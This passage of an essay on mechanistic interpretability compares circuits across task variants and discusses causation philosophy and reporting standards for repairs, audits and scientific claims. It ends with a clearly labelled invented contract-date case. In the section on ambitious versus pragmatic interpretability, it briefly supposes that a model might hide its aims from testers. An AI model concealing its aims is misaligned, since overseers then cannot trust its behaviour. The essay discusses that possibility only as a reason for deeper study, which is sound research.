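Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. It is mostly the two circuits put together: 28% of its connections were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. An investigator who saw only its high faithfulness might think that the model had one mechanism for both tasks.

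The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or whether the verb was active or passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded sampling noise. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did.

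In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth item. If the failures involved late items, a scientist who had studied only early ones would have the wrong circuit. But the only clear evidence of separate mechanisms comes from the 7 pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. When one circuit works on both variants, its mechanism may include the one the other circuit uses.

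Rai and colleagues propose separating mechanisms by grouping the prompts before averaging. They list the connections that matter on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar lists, and search for one circuit per cluster. In all 7 of the clearest cases, this put the two variants mostly into different clusters. The resulting circuits separated the variants clearly in 4 of these cases and more weakly in another, whereas random grouping separated them in 2. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

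This is a promising way to sort failures by cause, but it is untested on very rare ones. In a search set of 600 prompts, a failure with a rate of 2% would give about 12 examples, which the method could easily merge into a larger cluster. In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, but a debugger wouldn't know how many causes to look for. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right for debugging too.

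How much two prompts appear to share also depends on whether we compare connections or attention heads. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found almost no overlap between the important connections for two groups of sentence templates. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found attention heads that a model reuses when the wording changes. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes words about cities in questions about capitals, whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. Both findings can be right, because two prompts may use the same head through different connections.

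### Components that every task needs

A circuit can be stable across prompts and still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and the indirect-object task, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. It took the top 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components that made the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts. A component that mattered on only 2% of prompts would be excluded, however large its effect.

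They measured consistency by the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure how specific a circuit was to its task, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on it when another task's circuit is removed.

They also compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either.

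| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard index between two tasks' circuits | 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma 2 models | At most 0.19 in any model, except between two related science exams |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical. But more than 90% of the components in the Gemma 2 circuits were MLP layers, which probably do work that most tasks need, so the overlap doesn't mean that the models solve both tasks in the same way.

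Earlier researchers often took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. One team found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani point out that a component may appear in two circuits just because the model needs it for everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Three of these were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

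Removing a whole circuit of this kind would be a poor repair, since it would damage unrelated tasks about as much as the target task. The neuron circuits are more promising targets because they mostly affect their own task, though removing the one for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged. But the neurons that matter on one failing prompt may mostly differ from those that matter on the next. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

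The size of the overlap also depends on how investigators score components. The figures in the table come from a gradient method. With a second method, the specificity gap for heads and MLP layers rose to 5.4 points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that the gradient method found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Scientists should therefore try more than one method before claiming that two tasks do or don't share a mechanism.

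Some tasks do have components of their own. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Comparing a circuit with those of unrelated tasks can therefore help a debugger find more specific targets, although this worked well for only one of the six tasks, addition.

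### Different circuits can perform one computation

While averaging can merge different mechanisms, comparing circuits can make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control condition that drew on all four. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

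Circuits for rare and common words had different connections. To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that were common to all five conditions. They added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved there and elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition where they found the connections.

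The result ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A control experiment makes these results more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for copying and recall. Transfer efficiency between the two tasks was about −6% in those models, so the method can detect separate mechanisms.

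Makou and colleagues conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, though they don't claim that all such differences are illusory. They consider three explanations for why searches return different circuits: the search may be unstable, several subgraphs may represent the same computation equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two explanations. It is compatible with the third but doesn't test it. A test would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

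This resolves much of a scientist's worry about non-uniqueness, at least for this task, because the different circuits seem to support the same description of what the model does. The auditor's worry remains, because two independent pathways that copied words in the same way would also transfer perfectly, and disabling one would leave the other able to produce the failure. Removing any one of the 75 circuits did cut accuracy to below 0.5%, but the low-overlap subgraphs in GPT-2 small showed that passing this test does not rule out another route.

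In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject-verb agreement, so it isn't a general rule. Still, a debugger whose failures involve rare words should search for circuits using those words, even if the mechanism is the same for all words.

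These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, because changing how common the words are is different from changing an item's position. The two teams' results differ on how well overlap predicts transfer. Within each model, Makou and colleagues found almost no relation between how much two circuits overlapped and how well they transferred. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the pairs that failed in both directions overlapped least, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45, but overlap did not separate pairs that worked in both directions (0.54) from pairs that worked in only one (0.55). Running each circuit on the other's prompts tests transfer more directly than measuring overlap does.

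*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the internal features that let a probe detect concepts such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts, a core set of features recurred while the less central ones varied. The core consisted of the features that best predicted the probe's output. Selecting features this way probably favours those that recur, and could easily leave out a feature responsible for one unusual error.

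### A repair whose explanation fails on a new case

The opposite case starts with a single failure and a repair that works. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8. The model made this mistake every time with a question-and-answer prompt, but never with a simpler prompt format.

Sandoval took the attention outputs of layer 10 from a run with the simple layout and inserted them into a run with the failing layout. This corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and the reverse swap caused the error in all 1,000. Any 8 even-numbered heads, out of the layer's 32 heads, were enough for the repair. Seven were not enough, and no number of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads compare numbers and the odd-numbered ones do something else.

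The repair looks excellent to a debugger who only needs to fix this question. But the 1,000 trials repeat one question at a setting where the model normally gives the same answer each time, so they add little evidence about other numbers. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers, three of which the model answered correctly without the repair. The model failed on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair never worked there, so it fixed one of the two pairs the model got wrong.

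Sandoval suggests that the model may split numbers with two digits before the decimal point into different tokens. Another possible reason is that the inserted activations did not contain a correct answer, since the model's answer to this pair was unclear even in the simple layout. Either way, the rule that the even-numbered heads compare numbers did not predict the result. The rule also needs stronger evidence because heads in a layer run in parallel, and their numbering has no obvious connection to what they do.

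Work on steering suggests that this kind of mismatch occurs more widely. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and Rosenbusch (2026) studied function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads that strongly affect task performance. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from different question formats. Opiełka and Rosenbusch also built vectors from heads that represented a concept consistently across formats. Function vectors steered the model better in their original format, but the consistent heads' vectors carried over better to other formats. A debugger who tests only the original format would choose the function vector, while a scientist looking for the general concept would choose the vector from the consistent heads.

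A debugger who ignores the scientific standard loses a way to predict which other inputs will fail and whether the repair will cover them. Each new failure then looks like a separate fault, which the debugger usually learns about from a user's complaint and has to trace to its cause again. The debugger can often avoid much of this without a complete theory by writing down what the explanation implies about a few inputs not used in the search, then running them before releasing the repair. For the decimal error, one extra prompt comparing 10.9 with 10.11 showed that the repair fixed fewer cases than the explanation implied.

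## Which standard should decide, and what should the report say?

The right standard depends on the decision a finding has to support. Philosophers have long argued about whether what counts as a cause also depends on people's purposes. Their arguments help distinguish between what an investigator may choose and what they have to find out.

### Causes as handles

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood describes a car that skids on a corner, hits the kerb and overturns. The driver says the cause was cornering too fast, the road surveyor says it was the road surface, and the manufacturer says it was the car's design. Each names something they could have changed and draws a different lesson for next time.

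Collingwood thinks that people in practical fields such as medicine and engineering normally use the word "cause" in this way. For them, a cause is something they can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. *Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020) explains that Collingwood concluded that the cause of an event can differ from person to person, because people differ in what they can control. Douglas Gasking took a similar view in 1955 and compared causal knowledge to recipes. Someone who knows that heat makes iron glow has a recipe for making it glow.

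Under the repair standard, we also look for handles. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, Dray gives a good argument for accepting a handle even when nobody has a theory of how it works. Florence Nightingale and her nurses could have discovered that dirt causes disease without knowing about germs, by seeing disease fall when they cleaned a hospital and rise again when they let the cleaning slip. Dray argues that this kind of control is enough to show that dirt is a cause, whereas a correlation alone could mean that dirt and disease have a common cause. But he adds that such a cause need not explain its effect. A debugger may likewise have good evidence that a component controls a failure without knowing why.

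People who name different causes don't necessarily disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* describes another of his examples, in which a car stops on a steep hill. A physicist explains that driving uphill takes more power than driving on the level. A mechanic holds up a loose cable and says the car is running on three cylinders. Collingwood thinks both explanations are right because they answer different questions. The mechanic's explanation is more useful to a driver who can reattach the cable but can't change the slope.

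Similarly, a debugger and a scientist can list different components without contradicting each other, but two scientists who describe the same mechanism in incompatible ways do contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results weren't directly comparable because they had used different experimental methods.

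One objection to Collingwood's view is that some causes are beyond anyone's control. Strandin points out that the view seems to rule out untreatable genetic causes of disease. Similarly, in the medical image models, debuggers left some heads alone because correct diagnoses depended on them. Those heads were poor targets for intervention, but they were still among the causes.

### What the investigator can choose

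James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) keeps the link between causes and manipulation, but doesn't require that a person be able to manipulate them. In his interventionist theory, X causes Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, even a natural process can count as an intervention, so causal claims can be true in a world without people. On this view, speed, road surface and car design can all be real causes of the accident, and people's interests only affect which causes they mention.

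Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that causation still has a subjective element, as colour does. He argues that we can't explain why people have the concept of red without mentioning how things look to them, or why they have the concept of a cause without mentioning that they act on the world. Someone investigating a network doesn't need to settle this dispute, because they can choose which experiment to run but not its result.

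Woodward's definition of an intervention is more useful in practice, because it shows how successful control can mislead. An intervention on X must affect Y only through X. If patients recover because taking any pill encourages them, giving them a drug will increase recoveries even if the drug itself has no effect. Similarly, edits to random layers of GPT2-XL reduced toxic text but also made the text less coherent, which may explain some of the drop. Dray's argument therefore supports blaming a component only if the investigator controlled the failure through that component and not through some other effect of the edit.

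The encyclopedia also distinguishes total causes from direct causes. Suppose a component adds 3 to a failure score but also makes a later component subtract 3. Changing the first component doesn't change the score overall, so it isn't a total cause. It is still a direct cause, because changing it does alter the score if the investigator holds the later component fixed. A debugger who wants to adjust one component needs a total cause, while a scientist explaining how the network works also needs the direct causes, including those whose effects cancel.

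Combining interventions can also reveal a backup. The encyclopedia gives the example of a gene complex that produces a trait and a second complex that takes over if the first is inactive. A geneticist can vary the first complex while keeping the second inactive, then vary the second while keeping the first inactive. The first experiment shows what normally produces the trait, which a scientist wants to know, and the second shows what else could produce it, which an auditor wants to know.

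### How much understanding to aim for

Interpretability researchers disagree about how far explanations should go beyond what a practical problem requires. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a pragmatic programme, which starts from concrete problems and judges methods by whether they help solve them. Supporters of a more ambitious programme want to fully understand how networks work, even if simpler methods would bring benefits sooner.

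Pragmatists argue that full understanding is probably out of reach because a large network contains more detail than anyone can keep in mind. Even to answer a single question completely, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which is hard when components compensate for or oppose one another. Auditors face the same difficulty, so the ambitious programme may never provide the assurance that would be one of the best reasons to pursue it.

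Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that a repair nobody understands can stop working without warning. They compare making such a repair to changing a program's settings at random until it runs. They also think that understanding matters most when behaviour can't settle the question, for example when a model might be hiding its aims, and that knowledge of how networks work is more likely to carry over to future models. A pragmatist can answer the first point by retesting the model after every change, which takes much less work than explaining it. But retesting finds only the failures that the tests cover, so this answer is weaker when a model might be hiding its aims.

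The ambitious programme also doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful. OpenAI researchers have trained small models with very few connections, and the circuits they found in these models were much simpler than the 26-head indirect-object circuit. This is encouraging for scientists, but it doesn't yet help an auditor much, because an auditor usually has to examine an existing model rather than train a new one that is easier to explain.

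Méloux and colleagues, who found many valid explanations of tiny networks, describe a similar choice. Researchers can accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network, or they can look for stricter criteria that only one explanation meets. The first option is enough for most repairs, but a scientist may have reason to prefer the second. An auditor doesn't need a unique explanation, as long as every route to the failure passes through at least one of the blamed components.

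Lan and colleagues discuss the objection that practical results, such as successfully steering a model, are all the evidence anyone needs. They reply that someone still has to define what it means for steering to work. If a benchmark turns out to have missed cases that matter in use, researchers should repeat the test on more representative cases. This is a good reply to someone who relies on a single benchmark. But a careful pragmatist could agree with all of it, because it is a reason to test outcomes better and doesn't show that a repair needs a mechanistic explanation.

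### Matching the standard to the decision

The two programmes disagree mainly about where to direct research effort. For a particular finding, the decision at hand usually makes clear which standard to use.

| Decision | Standard | What the evidence has to show | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship a patch | Repair | Fewer failures on new inputs, at an acceptable cost | Where the failure starts |
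| Certify that a set of components is the only source | Audit | No route outside the set, within the stated conditions | How each component works |
| Publish a mechanism | Science | Correct predictions about new inputs and interventions | Whether anyone can use it for a repair |

A patch is the easiest of these to justify, unless a mistake would do serious harm before anyone noticed or the developer is releasing the weights and can't take them back. In those cases, the developer should also search for other routes and test the patch under further training.

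For a language model, an auditor can usually certify only an upper limit on the failure rate. The auditor doesn't need to mention components in such a certificate. It would be misleading to present it as a claim that the developer has found and removed the source of the failure.

A scientist can publish a well-tested mechanism even if it gives no good way to repair the model, for example, when the components involved also support behaviour that users want.

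If the standard depends on the purpose, a developer could run the experiments first and then choose whichever standard the results meet. The best protection is to write down the decision, the standard and the thresholds before seeing the results. As a related check, Lan and colleagues suggest auditing tools that could show whether researchers stated a hypothesis before or after an experiment. The thresholds should also reflect the interests of the people harmed by the remaining failures, who may not include the person who wants to ship the patch.

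### What a finding should state

Two proposals from 2026 discuss what researchers need to show before they claim to have found a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience to separate the steps between an observation and a mechanism. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing experiments after publication and gradually agree on guidelines, the details of which are deliberately left for later. Neither proposal gives a standard form for reporting a finding, but together they suggest that a report should cover at least the components, the intervention, the inputs, the side effects and the alternatives the researchers searched for.

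#### Components and interventions

A report should name both the components found and the kinds of component the search could have returned. A search over attention heads will return attention heads, even if the behaviour depends on directions spread across many of them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. They cite the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it.

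The report should also describe exactly how the investigator changed the components, including any replacement value, and give the results of making the same change to randomly chosen components. Hu and colleagues warn against inferring a component's function from the fact that changing it has an effect. In zebra finches, for instance, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other parts of the circuit, so that experiment alone would exaggerate the region's role.

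To show what a component does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating its supposed operation and working out what else should change if the account is right. Suppose someone thinks a head copies a name. Ablating the head might stop the model from giving that name for many reasons. It is much better evidence of copying if inserting a different name into the head's output makes the model give the new name.

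#### Inputs and side effects

Readers need to know which inputs the investigator used to find the components and which they used to test them. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random samples or full datasets and reporting failures as well as successes. For activation patching, they also recommend using several sets of prompts.

The side effects should include changes in general performance and any new failures. An overall failure rate can hide new failures if the repair fixes many more than it causes. This matters when the new failures are worse than the old ones or affect different people.

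#### Alternatives

Finally, the report should say how the investigator looked for other components and which combinations of components the experiments covered. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows why combinations matter. Before a mouse moves, neural activity on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. They needed both results to see that one side could restore the other's activity.

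If a search finds no alternative, the report should say that the search found none, not that none exists. It helps to add whether the same search could find a backup that the investigator had planted.

Some researchers may worry that a list like this would restrict their work or encourage box-ticking. Lan and colleagues share the second concern. They say that meeting a guideline should not count as proof that a study is good, and they want to keep the requirements to a minimum. They cite a precedent from biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments so that others could interpret and reproduce them. A short list like this restricts how researchers report an experiment much more than how they carry it out.

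### An invented investigation

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company uses a language model to find the payment date in contracts. On 500 known contracts, the model gives the wrong date 200 times. An engineer searches the attention heads and finds six that seem to be involved. Replacing each head's output with its average over many contracts reduces the number of wrong dates to 10.

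The engineer then draws 1,000 new contracts at random from the company's recent work. The original model gets 400 of them wrong, and the repaired model gets 90 wrong. The original model also got 80 of those 90 wrong, but it got the other 10 right, so the repair caused those 10 errors. The model's accuracy on other questions about contracts falls from 91% to 90%.

The 9% is a better guide than the 2% to how the repair will work in use, because the engineer chose the six heads for their effect on the original 500 contracts. The 95% confidence interval for the new rate is about 7% to 11%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 2%. If the company processes 10,000 similar contracts a month, the repair would prevent about 3,100 wrong dates, which may be a good reason to ship it. About 900 would remain, so an auditor couldn't certify that the failure has gone.

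#### What the second set means

A second search, which excludes the six heads, finds eight others. Replacing only these eight reduces the failures on the known contracts to 3%. This result does not establish that the eight heads are a backup that could produce the wrong dates without the first six.

Most routes to the failure probably need both sets of heads, because replacing either set stops most of the failures. If each set could produce the failure alone, replacing one would leave the other able to produce it. This reasoning assumes that the rest of the network doesn't suppress a route that remains intact. In a route that needs both sets, the first six heads might pick out the wrong date, for example, and the other eight might carry it to the output.

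The engineer could test this by holding the eight heads at their outputs from a failing run while replacing the six. If the model still gives the wrong date, the six heads probably act through the eight. If it gives the right date, the six must also contribute in some other way. The evidence that other components can produce the failure is the wrong dates that remain after the repair, not the discovery of the second set.

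#### Testing a mechanism

A scientist studying the same model suspects that the six heads copy whichever date is nearest to the word "due". To test this, the scientist takes pairs of new contracts with different dates next to that word and inserts the six heads' outputs from one contract into a run on the other. In 164 of 200 pairs (82%), the model gives the date that the copying account predicts. With six randomly chosen heads, this happens only twice.

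This is good evidence that the heads often copy a date. It doesn't explain the other 36 cases or show that another model would use the same mechanism.

#### The sentences

The results would justify a different sentence under each standard.

| Standard | What the report can say |
|---|---|
| Repair | Replacing six attention heads' outputs with their averages cut wrong dates from 40% to 9% on 1,000 new contracts, caused 10 new errors and lowered accuracy on other questions from 91% to 90%. |
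| Audit | With those six heads replaced, the model still gave the wrong date on 9% of the new contracts, so other components can produce the failure. |
| Science | Inserting the six heads' outputs produced the date predicted by a copying account in 82% of 200 new pairs of contracts, which supports that account in this model but leaves some cases unexplained. |

None of the standards would justify the sentence "We found the six heads that cause the wrong dates and fixed the problem." It suggests that no other heads are involved, although replacing eight others worked almost as well on the known contracts. The problem also isn't fixed, because 9% of new contracts still get a wrong date.

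The full report should also mention the second search, even if the company ships only the first repair. It should state that the engineer tested the eight heads only on known contracts, and that nobody has yet checked whether either repair still works after further training.
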